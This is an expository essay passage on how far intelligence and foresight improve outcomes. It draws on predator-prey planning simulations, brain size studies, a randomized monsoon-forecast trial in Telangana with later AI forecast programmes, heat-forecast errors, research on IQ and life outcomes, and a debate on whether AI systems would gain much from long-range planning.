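The prey had a complete map of the arena and an accurate model of the predator, including its speed and how often it moved at random. Mugan and MacIver gave the prey this knowledge to isolate the effect of planning, because otherwise they would have had to guess how fast the animals learn and how wrong their maps are. The simulation therefore shows how much prediction helps an animal that already predicts well, but not that an animal could learn to predict that well. Planning with a wrong model can also do harm.

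Mugan and MacIver's setup both helped and hindered the prey that relied on habit. These prey started with routes that a planner had already found, which saved them fatal trial and error. But they couldn't react to anything once they had set off, and few real animals are so rigid. A stronger rival to planning would be prey that responded to the predator's current position without simulating the future. The grid allows only about 50,000 (225 × 225) combinations of prey and predator positions, so in a single arena such prey could in principle learn a good move for each one, at least while the predator was in view. MacIver and Finlay argue that learning habits for such a changeable situation would take an intractable amount of computation. This is plausible for a real landscape, but less so for one small arena that never changes.

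Only the prey planned, because simulating two planners would have taken too much computing power. The predator chased the prey without knowing where it was going. Mugan and MacIver don't expect this simplification to affect their main findings. But a predator that knew about the safe square could wait beside it, and the prey would probably survive less often.

The simulation also extended visual range at most fifteenfold, well short of a hundredfold. Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that no animal could plan the way their program does, and they regard its performance as an upper bound. Some of the differences they found not to be significant may be small advantages that the trials failed to detect. In the arenas that resembled coastal seabeds, the difference between planning and habit had a *p*-value of 0.07, which means that a difference at least that large would arise by chance 7% of the time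 if the two were equally good.

*Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022) describes a later experiment with live laboratory mice. The mice crossed a large arena with obstacles to reach a reward, while a roaming robot gave them an unpleasant puff of air if it caught them. The share of runs a mouse finished without a puff stood in for its survival rate and was the target for a planning program. This task is much closer to a real chase than a grid is. But even if a program matches the mice by planning, the mice themselves may not be planning.

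Mugan and MacIver suggest that patchy landscapes and long sight helped planning to evolve on land. Reptiles are a difficulty for this idea. Many have good eyesight and have lived in the same landscapes as mammals and birds, yet there is little evidence that they plan. Perhaps nobody has looked hard enough, or their eyes are too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs. Mugan and MacIver favour a third explanation, that planning takes too much computation for them. The time it takes grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, whereas looking up a habit takes the same time however long the habit is. Warm-blooded animals that weigh more than a kilogram have brains 10 to 40 times larger, relative to their bodies, than cold-blooded animals do, and warmth makes those brains run faster.

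### Larger brains in changing environments

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, species with larger brains should survive better when their surroundings change, because intelligence helps animals deal with trouble. Biologists usually measure brain size relative to body size, which is only a rough guide to intelligence and doesn't measure planning.

Species that people have moved to new places provide a fairly direct test, since the animals didn't choose to go there. *Smart Moves* found that introduced amphibians and reptiles with larger brains were more likely to establish a population. The pattern held in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions, and *Smart Moves* cites the same trend in birds and mammals. But in Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. *Smart Moves* suggests that food is scarcer there, so the benefits of a larger brain may not make up for the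 energy it uses.

*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compared mammals that died out in that period with those that survived. Extinction was more likely for species with larger bodies and less likely for those with larger brains. The survivors don't seem to have evolved larger brains in response to the crisis, so it is more likely that species that already had them coped better. The study found no support for the idea that slow breeding raised the risk for larger-brained animals, even though they tend to mature and breed more slowly and so take longer to recover from losses.

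Evidence about where large-brained species live is weaker. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared over 1,200 species and found that larger brains were more common where the environment varied more. Birds may have evolved larger brains after moving to these places, or they may already have had them. The pattern doesn't show in either case that individual birds with larger brains live longer. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* cites more relevant earlier findings that birds with larger brains keep steadier populations when conditions vary.

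Cities are new environments too, but studies of urban birds have had conflicting results. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* found that species with larger brains were more likely to have moved into cities. Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015), in *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*, compared 93 sites in Oslo with 188 forest and farmland sites around the city. How widespread a species was nearby, along with where it bred and nested, best predicted how widespread it was in Oslo. Common birds have more chances to settle in a city than rare ones, so a study that ignores how common each species is can mistake this effect for an effect of brain size.

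The results from islands are also mixed. According to the review *How to behave when marooned*, brain size did not predict which of 40 species of crows and ravens could colonize islands, but in a comparison of more than 1,900 bird species, those on islands had larger brains than those elsewhere. Both findings can be true if large brains do little to help birds reach an island but are useful once the birds live there.

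Mammals with larger brains also tend to have smaller litters. In marsupials, this was the only clear association that *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found between brain size and the traits it tested. The claim that intelligence improves outcomes is about agents with equal resources, but a species that evolves a larger brain has less energy for other things, so it can become more intelligent and still leave fewer descendants.

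Some birds survive without a large brain even where conditions change a great deal. Grouse live all year in cold, seasonal habitats that should favour large brains, yet their brains are relatively small. *Alternative ecological strategies* attributes the split between large-brained and small-brained birds in such habitats to different ways of surviving there.

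## Farmers told when the monsoon will come

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide what to plant, and on how much land, before they know when the summer monsoon will arrive. It usually comes in early to mid-June, but the date has a standard deviation of about 20 days, and a late start shortens the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Indian district records that a monsoon three weeks late cuts rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. The loss is much the same even when the season's total rainfall doesn't change.

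In 2022, they ran a randomized trial in 250 villages with little irrigation, with about five farmers in each. They offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, farmers in 50 others insurance against a late monsoon, and farmers in the remaining 100 neither. Because they assigned villages at random, farmers with and without the forecast should have been equally capable on average, so the trial tests the value of forewarning among people of similar intelligence.

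The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses climate data from the preceding months to predict the monsoon's arrival over a particular region about 40 days ahead. The researchers told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. India's official forecast comes only about two weeks ahead and covers Kerala, in the far south, where the monsoon's arrival date is almost unrelated to its arrival date anywhere else in the country.

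The Potsdam forecast for 2022 was that rain would begin between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell of about ten days and then continuous rain. All three predictions were correct.

### From warning to belief

To measure beliefs about when the monsoon would arrive, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over roughly two-week periods, putting more beans on the periods they thought more likely. Some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. Nearly half of this variation was between farmers in the same village, so they weren't just repeating a shared local opinion.

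About two weeks after the first visit, farmers without the forecast were wrong about the monsoon's arrival by an average of 0.70 of a period, or roughly ten days. Farmers in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date, with an error of about seven days.

A partial shift makes sense because the forecast had been wrong in about a quarter of past years, but the farmers seem to have been cautious. Suppose a farmer knew only that the date varies by about 20 days and that the forecast's typical error was about 6 days, which fits its record. If the dates and the errors both follow a bell curve, the farmer should move about 90% of the way to the forecast. Many farmers may have been surer of their own view than this example assumes, and some had declined the forecast, but limited trust in a new source probably explains part of the gap.

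### Why the same forecast led to opposite plans

An early monsoon makes seed, fertilizer and labour more productive, so farmers who expect one should invest more. The 2022 forecast was for an average date. This was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. Burlig and colleagues divided farmers into thirds by their original expectations and compared those in forecast villages with those who had similar expectations but no forecast:

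| Effect of the forecast on | Expected early rain | Expected an average date | Expected late rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22%\* | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on the farm | −9% | −4% | +31%\* |
| Overall investment, in standard deviations | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.31\* |
| Harvest by weight | −25%\* | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |

An asterisk marks an effect with a *p*-value below 0.05. The measure of overall investment combines land, spending and whether the farmer grew a cash crop such as cotton. Farmers who had expected late rain were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop.

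Both responses were sensible because the two groups of farmers had started with opposite mistakes. Without the forecast, the optimists would have planted land that a later monsoon made less productive, while the pessimists would have left good land idle. Farmers who already had the right date changed little. This fits Good's theorem, which says that information is valuable only if it might change what a person does. The two responses also nearly cancel out, so the average effect on investment alone would suggest that the forecast did nothing.

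Insurance, by contrast, didn't tell farmers when the monsoon would come, and their beliefs didn't change. It paid up to about $190 if the monsoon was at least 15 days late. Compared with similar farmers without insurance, insured farmers invested 0.24 standard deviations more if they expected early rain and 0.17 more if they expected average rain. Those who expected late rain invested no more than before. Insurance thus encouraged the optimists to plant more in a season that was going to be worse than they thought, and it didn't correct the pessimists' beliefs.

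### The July floods

Farmers who had expected late rain spent $442 more on their farms because of the forecast, but their profits were no higher. Heavy floods hit Telangana in early July, and the forecast covered only the start of the monsoon. These farmers may have lost more in the floods than others did, because they had invested more and planted more valuable crops.

Burlig and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses. In this group, the forecast raised harvests by 57% among farmers who had expected late rain. It also raised their profits by an estimated $498, though the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Farmers seem not to have blamed the forecast for the floods, since their trust in it rose over the season. Those who lost crops to flooding rated it 7.1 out of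 10 on average, compared with 6.8 among those who didn't.

Households in forecast villages spent 7% more on food per person, about $14.10 a month instead of $13.20. The *p*-value is 0.04, but food spending was one of five measures of well-being, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing all five. An index combining the five rose by 0.06 standard deviations, with a *p*-value just under 0.05.

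Well-being rose most among farmers who had expected early rain, even though their farm profits appear to have fallen by about $400. Some may have moved into other work. This group was 42% more likely to run a business outside farming, though that could be due to chance, and the estimated extra business profit was only $80. The trial is good evidence that an accurate warning improves farmers' plans, but weaker evidence that it makes them better off.

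Later accounts describe larger benefits. EPIC India reports that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* credits monsoon forecasts in the same two districts with net savings of up to $560 per farmer. In the October 2025 version of the trial paper, the average gain in net savings is $184 and isn't statistically significant.

### Forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth.

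The year was a good test of the new forecasts because the monsoon reached southern India early, moved north for about a week and then stopped for nearly three weeks. A farmer further north who relied on the early start in the south would have expected rain too soon, but the forecasts predicted the pause.

IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% of farmers who received the messages said they had changed their planting decisions in response, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. But the surveys had no comparison group, and some of these farmers would have changed their plans anyway. Government call centres conducted the surveys, so farmers may have given the answer they thought the callers wanted.

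A randomized comparison in the state of Odisha avoids some of these problems. Farmers in 57 areas got voice calls as well as text messages, while farmers in 61 others got only the texts, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. PxD, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, lists the experiment as completed but gives no results. Because both groups got the forecast, the comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself.

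The India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based monsoon forecast in May 2026. It covers 3,196 administrative areas and is typically off by about four days, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). According to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*, Telangana's agriculture department has arranged to send farmers these forecasts as texts, voice notes and images.

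In 2026 the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, but it came on 4 June (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). By the middle of June it had stalled and the country was 38% short of rain (Sangomla, 2026, *India's monsoon has hit a pause*). The nine-day error over Kerala doesn't show how well the new local forecasts did, because the date the monsoon reaches Kerala is a poor guide to when it reaches the rest of India.

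The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring forecasts of this kind to 100 million farmers within three years. But the evidence on how they affect harvests and incomes still comes largely from the Telangana trial.

### What farmers already know

A forecast may be fairly accurate and still be worse than a farmer's own judgement. Forecasters often compare their predictions with the monsoon's historical median start date. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that this test is too easy, because farmers can see whether the rain has started.

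In one part of India, the historical record gives the monsoon a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June. A farmer who has seen no sustained rain by that date can rule out all the earlier ones, which raises the chance to 42%. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability,

P(starts next week, given no start yet) = P(starts next week) / P(no start yet).

The two figures imply that the monsoon hasn't started by 26 June in about 21% of years, since 0.09 / 0.21 is roughly 0.42. Suppose a new model gives a 25% chance that the monsoon will start in the coming week, and it does. The model looks good next to the historical 9%, but a farmer who knew the monsoon hadn't started yet could already put the chance at about 42%.

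Aitken and colleagues built a statistical model of these changing expectations and used it as the benchmark. NeuralGCM's unadjusted forecasts were overconfident and did not beat it. Even after correction, they did worse than the statistical model on some measures at longer lead times. The blend of the two that went to farmers did better than either alone. Its error was about 15% lower than the statistical model's for forecasts one week ahead, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

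A farmer can gain even from a mediocre forecast by combining it sensibly with other knowledge. But some farmers will take the forecast at face value, and they are worse off if it is less accurate than what they already knew. Aitken and colleagues conclude that forecasters should build farmers' existing information into the forecast before sending it out.

They also recommend giving probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. A 30% chance that early rain will be followed by a damaging dry spell may be too high for a family that lives off one crop, but acceptable for a family that also earns a wage. A message advising everyone to wait would suit only the first family.

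Aitken and colleagues would judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, since a single season's profits depend too much on luck, as the Telangana floods showed. Even without bad luck, profits can be a poor measure of benefit, because a farmer who fears drought may buy hardier seed with a lower average yield and be better off for the added safety despite earning less.

This is a reasonable test only if farmers understand how accurate the forecast is, because people also change their plans after a confident forecast that is wrong. The 2025 surveys are encouraging mainly because those forecasts had also done well when checked against the actual rainfall.

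### When the warning is wrong

Indian farmers had been acting on official forecasts long before these programmes. Rosenzweig and Udry (2014), in *Forecasting Profitability*, found that responses to the government's long-range monsoon forecasts explained much of the year-to-year change in how much farmers invested. But Burlig and colleagues, citing the pair's later work, note that the official forecast of total rainfall was unrelated to actual rainfall in much of the country. Where a forecast has no skill, farmers who spend more on seed and fertilizer because of it are no more likely to get the rain their returns depend on.

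Farmers responded more strongly to the forecast where it was more accurate, so many had presumably learned how far to trust it. *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) estimates that if forecasts across India were as accurate as they are in the best-served areas, they would be worth tens of billions of rupees to farmers and wage workers.

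A monsoon forecast can hurt farmers whether it is too early or too late. A farmer who expects rain too early may sow into dry soil and have to buy seed again, while one who expects it too late may leave land unplanted that would have produced a crop. In forecasts of heat and cold, errors in one direction cause most of the danger.

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared deaths in US counties from 2005 to 2017 with the temperature forecast issued the day before. They adjusted for the actual temperature, so the remaining differences should reflect what people did because of the forecast. On days with a forecast average above 30°C, each degree the forecast was too low led to 0.073 extra deaths per 100,000 people over six days, or about 3% of the deaths on an average day. When the forecast was too high, deaths didn't fall. In freezing weather, deaths rose when the forecast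 was too warm but showed no clear change when it was too cold.

Errors in opposite directions therefore don't cancel out. If half the forecasts for very hot days are one degree too cool and half are one degree too hot, the average effect is

½ × 0.073 + ½ × 0.002 ≈ 0.04

extra deaths per 100,000 people, even though the forecasts are right on average. Shrader and colleagues calculate that halving the typical error would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States. A 2026 follow-up, which Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026) describes, found that better forecasts could save thousands of lives from heat even as the climate warms.

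The asymmetry probably arises because people who expect the right temperature already take nearly all the precautions that matter, so preparing for an even hotter day adds little protection, while preparing for a milder one leaves some people exposed.

If forecasters exaggerated slightly, they might save lives at first, since some forecasts that were too mild would become accurate. But false alarms also do harm that doesn't appear in death records. On very hot days, people gave up about 40 minutes of leisure for each extra degree in the forecast, and households used slightly more electricity. People would probably also learn to discount the warnings. Shrader and colleagues found that forecasts had less effect on deaths in places where they were usually less accurate, although this comparison between counties is imprecise.

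### What a warning needs

A warning is useful only if it concerns something that affects people's decisions and is more accurate than what they would otherwise believe. It doesn't have to be precise: small errors grow too quickly for anyone to forecast the weather day by day a month ahead, but a farmer choosing between rice and cotton can use a forecast of the week when the monsoon is likely to start.

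How early a forecast has to come depends on what people need to do. One day's notice is enough to postpone outdoor work in a heatwave. Changing a crop, preparing more land or finding a job in the city takes weeks, so farmers who wait for the first rain may be too late. A perfect flood forecast in July would have come too late for many farmers in Telangana to choose another crop.

People also have to believe the warning. Before the trial, most farmers who had heard anything about the coming season relied on other farmers, and fewer than one in ten had heard from the government or its farm advisers. Burlig and colleagues worked with ICRISAT, a crop research institute with more than 50 years of experience in the state, and over 85% of farmers accepted the forecast. But trusting a forecast helps farmers only to the extent that it is accurate, as the official rainfall forecasts show.

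Finally, people need to be able to act on what they learn. A farmer with no spare land or credit can't plant more after good news, and one with no other income may have to plant even after bad news. Only 14% of households in the trial had a business outside farming.

Intelligence can help a farmer judge how far to trust a forecast and what to do about it, but it doesn't make up for a lack of land or money. A farmer in Telangana, however intelligent, also could not have worked out from the village when the monsoon would arrive.

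## Intelligence test scores and human lives

In the Telangana trial, some farmers received a forecast and others, equally capable on average, did not. Research on intelligence tests instead compares people who live in much the same world but differ in ability. People taking the tests complete number series, remember words or spot patterns. Someone who does well on one kind of task usually does well on the others, so psychologists combine the results into a single score, the IQ. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

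Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but IQ tests don't measure whether people achieve theirs, so whether high scorers do better in life is an empirical question.

### Predicting one's own survival

A long-running survey of English adults over 50 asks them how likely they are to reach a certain age, such as 75 or 85. *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (Dawson, 2025) used 30,120 of these answers from 3,946 people to test whether those with higher IQs estimated their chances more accurately. The IQ scores came from tasks such as learning a list of words and repeatedly subtracting seven.

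Dawson compared each answer with the chance of survival in official life tables. A heavy smoker has good reason to expect a shorter life than the tables suggest, so Dawson removed the part of the difference that age, health, smoking, drinking and the parents' lifespans could explain, and counted the rest as error. The errors averaged 18 percentage points, and about 58% were pessimistic.

People with higher scores made smaller errors in both directions, and the chances they gave varied less from one interview to the next.

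ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* reports the most quoted figures, which are predicted errors of 26.4 points for someone with an IQ of 70 and 12.1 points for someone with an IQ of 130. This gap matches Dawson's genetic estimates, in which each standard deviation of IQ cuts the error by about 18%. The plain association between test scores and errors is weaker, at roughly 10% per standard deviation. Over the four standard deviations from 70 to 130, that would cut the error by about a third, compared with more than half in the quoted figures.

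The genetic estimates are meant to show that higher intelligence causes greater accuracy. Children inherit a random half of each parent's genes. Dawson combined many genetic variants associated with IQ into one score for each person, used that score to predict their IQ, and checked whether people with higher predicted IQs made smaller errors. Wealth or schooling in adulthood can't change a person's genes, so neither can produce this link by influencing IQ.

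The method, called Mendelian randomization, works only if the variants affect people's forecasts solely through intelligence, but some may also affect personality or health. Inheritance of the variants is also random only between siblings. Across families, parents who pass on the favourable variants also tend to provide more education and a better home. Dawson adjusted for the parents' schooling and occupation, which should remove part of this problem. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, he says only that cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to biased judgements.

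A similar American survey has followed people long enough to compare their predictions with whether they actually died, which a life table can't show. *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?* (Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues, 2015) found that people with less education and lower cognitive scores predicted their own survival less accurately. *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (Dawson, 2023) compared what 36,312 people in Britain expected to happen to their finances with what happened next, year by year for a decade. Those with lower cognitive scores tended to be more over-optimistic about their finances.

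As with the monsoon forecasts, better predictions help only people who act on them. In *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025), Dawson describes early results from work with a doctoral student. People with high IQs invested more for retirement if they expected to live longer, while those with low IQs showed no such connection. If this holds up, higher scorers both predict their lifespans more accurately and act on those predictions. But their own predictions may not be the best available. For many decisions that depend on lifespan, Americans would do better to use the average survival rate than their own estimates.

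### An average advantage with many exceptions

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, brings together meta-analyses, which pool results from many earlier studies. His own meta-analysis covered about 59,000 to 85,000 people, depending on the outcome. The correlation between intelligence and later success was 0.56 for education, 0.43 for occupation and 0.20 for income. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

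Suppose IQ and income (on a suitable scale) both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.20. Someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, then has an expected income only 0.2 standard deviations above average, and incomes among people with that IQ vary almost as widely as in the whole population. That person has about a 58% chance of earning more than the median, compared with 42% for someone with an IQ of 85. In a random pair of people with these two scores, the one with the lower IQ earns more 39% of the time.

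For two people picked at random from the whole population, the chance that the one with the higher score also has the better outcome is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. The table applies this to Strenze's figures, along with one he cites for happiness.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation it accounts for | Pairs in which the higher scorer does better |
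|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| Happiness | 0.05 | 0.3% | 52% |

So the advantage holds on average, but exceptions are common. Few predictors of income do much better than intelligence test scores. Parents' income has the same correlation of 0.20, and a person's own level of education has a correlation of only 0.29.

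The low figure for happiness matters because a good outcome here means one that meets the person's own goals. Not everyone wants a degree or a high salary, and researchers study these partly because they are easy to measure. Happiness is closer to what most people want. However, it isn't all they want, and people may get used to success and stop reporting that it makes them happier.

### Living longer

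Nearly everyone wants to avoid an early death, so survival is a better test. On 4 June 1947, Scottish schools gave an intelligence test to almost every child born in 1936. Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, traced 65,765 of them up to age 79, by which time 25,979 had died. For each cause of death, the table shows how the risk at any given age changes with each extra standard deviation in the childhood score.

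| Cause of death | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | −28% |
| Coronary heart disease | −25% |
| Stroke | −24% |
| Injury | −19% |
| Cancers related to smoking | −18% |
| Dementia | −16% |
| Other cancers | −4% |

The difference between the two groups of cancers suggests that intelligence helps most where people can do something about the danger. People can decide not to smoke, but they have much less control over their risk of the other cancers. In a separate Scottish sample, adjusting for smoking and adult social position weakened the links between intelligence and causes of death by 16% to 58%. Intelligence may also be linked to longer life because a well-functioning brain is one sign of a body that works well in general. In that case, some of the more intelligent people would have lived longer whatever they decided.

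Studies in other countries show similar results. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* cites a meta-analysis of 16 cohort studies in which each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ was associated with a 21% lower risk of death. The figure was 25% for IQ in early adulthood.

### The family behind the score

Children of well-off parents, who can help them with schools, jobs and healthcare, also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Strenze describes three explanations for the link between scores and success. The ability itself may help people solve life's problems. A good home may raise both scores and success. Or colleges and employers may select people by tests that resemble IQ tests, which would help high scorers whether or not the ability is useful.

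Family background can't easily explain the whole link between test scores and income. If parents' social position had a correlation of 0.4 with their children's scores, it would need a correlation of 0.5 with the children's later income to produce, by itself, a correlation of 0.20 between scores and income (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20). The correlations Strenze reports between people's income and their parents' income, education or occupation are all 0.20 or less. He also cites many studies in which intelligence and family background each still predict success after adjusting for the other.

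But a parent's job title is a crude measure of a childhood, so these adjustments may miss a good deal. Comparing siblings gets around this, because they grow up in the same home. In *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017) followed 727 of the Scottish children born in 1936 and 1,580 of their younger siblings, all tested at about 11. An extra standard deviation of IQ went with a 24% lower risk of death across the whole group and a 21% lower risk within families. Differences between homes therefore explain little of the link between IQ and survival, though siblings still differ in their genes and childhood illnesses.

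Teenagers with higher cognitive scores tend to have a lower body mass index as adults, but *The association between cognitive ability and body mass index*, which draws on four long-term studies, found that most of this link disappears when siblings are compared. Intelligence may therefore be a major cause of some outcomes it is linked to, while family background largely explains its link to others.

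### Too intelligent for one's own good?

In 2021, the psychologists Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris used four long-term studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States to test whether intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 120. For most educational, occupational, health and social outcomes, they found either a steady benefit across the range of scores or practically no effect. Departures from a straight line were almost always too small to matter. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* found a similar pattern in Scotland, where the risk of death fell fairly steadily from the lowest scores to the highest.

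Sweden seemed to be an exception. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on the military conscription test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

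This finding is about how able the top earners are, which isn't the same as how much ability adds to a person's earnings. If some owners give the best-paid jobs in their firms to sons of average ability, the average ability of top earners falls, but a man with a higher score could still expect to earn more than a man with a lower one.

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used similar data from Finland to examine both how earnings vary with ability and how ability varies with earnings. Average earnings rose with ability throughout the range, most steeply near the top. Average ability also kept rising with earnings, even among the highest earners. But the scores of low and high earners overlapped a great deal. One in four men at the 10th percentile of earnings scored above the median score of men at the 80th percentile.

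Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later found nearly the same pattern in Norway as in Finland, with more than 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Nobody has fully explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that some Swedish top earners may take their income as returns on capital, which wage data leave out, or that future top earners tried less hard on the test. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) gives the first idea some support, since it found that ability predicts income from capital in Sweden much better than it predicts income from work. A general plateau looks unlikely, because the Finnish, Norwegian, British and American results all count against it.

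### Clever people with one-sided arguments

The familiar argument also assumes that an intelligent agent corrects for distorted information. A common source of distortion is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes. In a 2013 review, the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that people with higher intelligence show this bias about as much as anyone else.

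Part of their evidence came from experiments in which Stanovich and West asked more than 1,400 university students to rate contentious factual claims about matters such as smoking, drinking and religion. Smokers and non-smokers, for example, rated the claim about smoking differently. If intelligence reduced the bias, this gap should have been smaller among students with higher test scores, but it was hardly any smaller. But university students vary less in ability than the general population, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

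Intelligent people do better when told to put their opinions aside, for example when judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They can correct for the bias but often don't, perhaps because they don't see their own opinions as a distortion. Someone whose early experience was misleading may have the same difficulty.

The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that ability can even make the bias worse. They showed Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it more accurately. When the same figures were about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly if the right answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

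This stronger claim has not held up well. Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, with an analysis they had fixed in advance, and did not find that the political gap grew with numerical ability. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand also pointed out that people on opposite sides of politics start with different beliefs about the facts, and that even an unbiased reasoner will doubt a result that contradicts much of what they already know. Careful thinkers may therefore disagree more without any wish to defend their side. The evidence that intelligence gives little protection against myside bias is stronger than the evidence that it makes the bias worse.

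### Leaders and long-range plans

Most of the outcomes discussed so far depend on many small decisions with fairly quick feedback. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence matters less for decisions whose results take years to appear. They were asking whether AI systems could outmanoeuvre people by planning far ahead, but part of their evidence was about human leaders.

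Barak and Edelman argue that outcomes further in the future depend more on things nobody can predict, partly because small disturbances grow in chaotic systems. Being able to process more information therefore helps a great deal with writing a program or playing chess, but less with running a country for ten years. If it helped as much with long-range plans, we would expect the people who make such plans for a living to be exceptionally intelligent. In Swedish conscription data, politicians and chief executives score above average, but not above many doctors or engineers. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI system far better than people at short tasks might have only a small advantage in long-term strategy, and that people using AI tools for the short tasks could keep up with it.

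Critics replied that the scores of chief executives show little about how much intelligence helps in the job. Boards also choose people for their experience, contacts and ability to persuade, so a successful candidate need not have the highest IQ. As with the Swedish plateau, knowing how able leaders are doesn't tell us how much better an abler leader would do. One critic cited research using the same Swedish data, which found that chief executives with higher scores ran larger firms and earned more, although the effect was modest. Another pointed out that some executives consistently get better results than others, and that an IQ test may not measure what sets them apart.

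The critics also questioned whether unpredictability implies that advantages will be small. A planner can prepare for the distant future without foreseeing it, since money, knowledge and technology are useful in many possible futures. Small advantages can also accumulate. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 3%, the first will be about 78% larger after 30 years, even if neither can forecast more than a year ahead.

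These replies weaken the conclusion about strategy more than the claim about prediction. Barak and Edelman are probably right that extra ability improves long-range forecasts less than short-range ones, but long-term success doesn't depend only on long-term forecasts.

Forecasting contests test the claim about prediction more directly. Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics over two years. People with higher cognitive ability were more accurate, but so were those who knew more about politics, were more open-minded, had training in probability, worked in teams or updated their forecasts more often. Someone of ordinary intelligence can have several of these advantages.

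The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, reports that the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Their skill let them forecast about three times as far ahead, a large advantage, although they had more than intelligence in their favour. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. Being able to forecast three times as far ahead helps little with events much further away than that.

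AI systems have recently caught up with good human forecasters. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI system had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

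The bots' rapid progress shows that better information processing still improved forecasts of events a few months away, at least up to the level of skilled professionals. The tie could mean that both groups are near the limit of what anyone can predict on such questions, or that the bots were still improving and would soon overtake the professionals. If the bots pull clearly ahead in later seasons, that would show the professionals were not at the limit.

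## Looking further ahead with a flawed model

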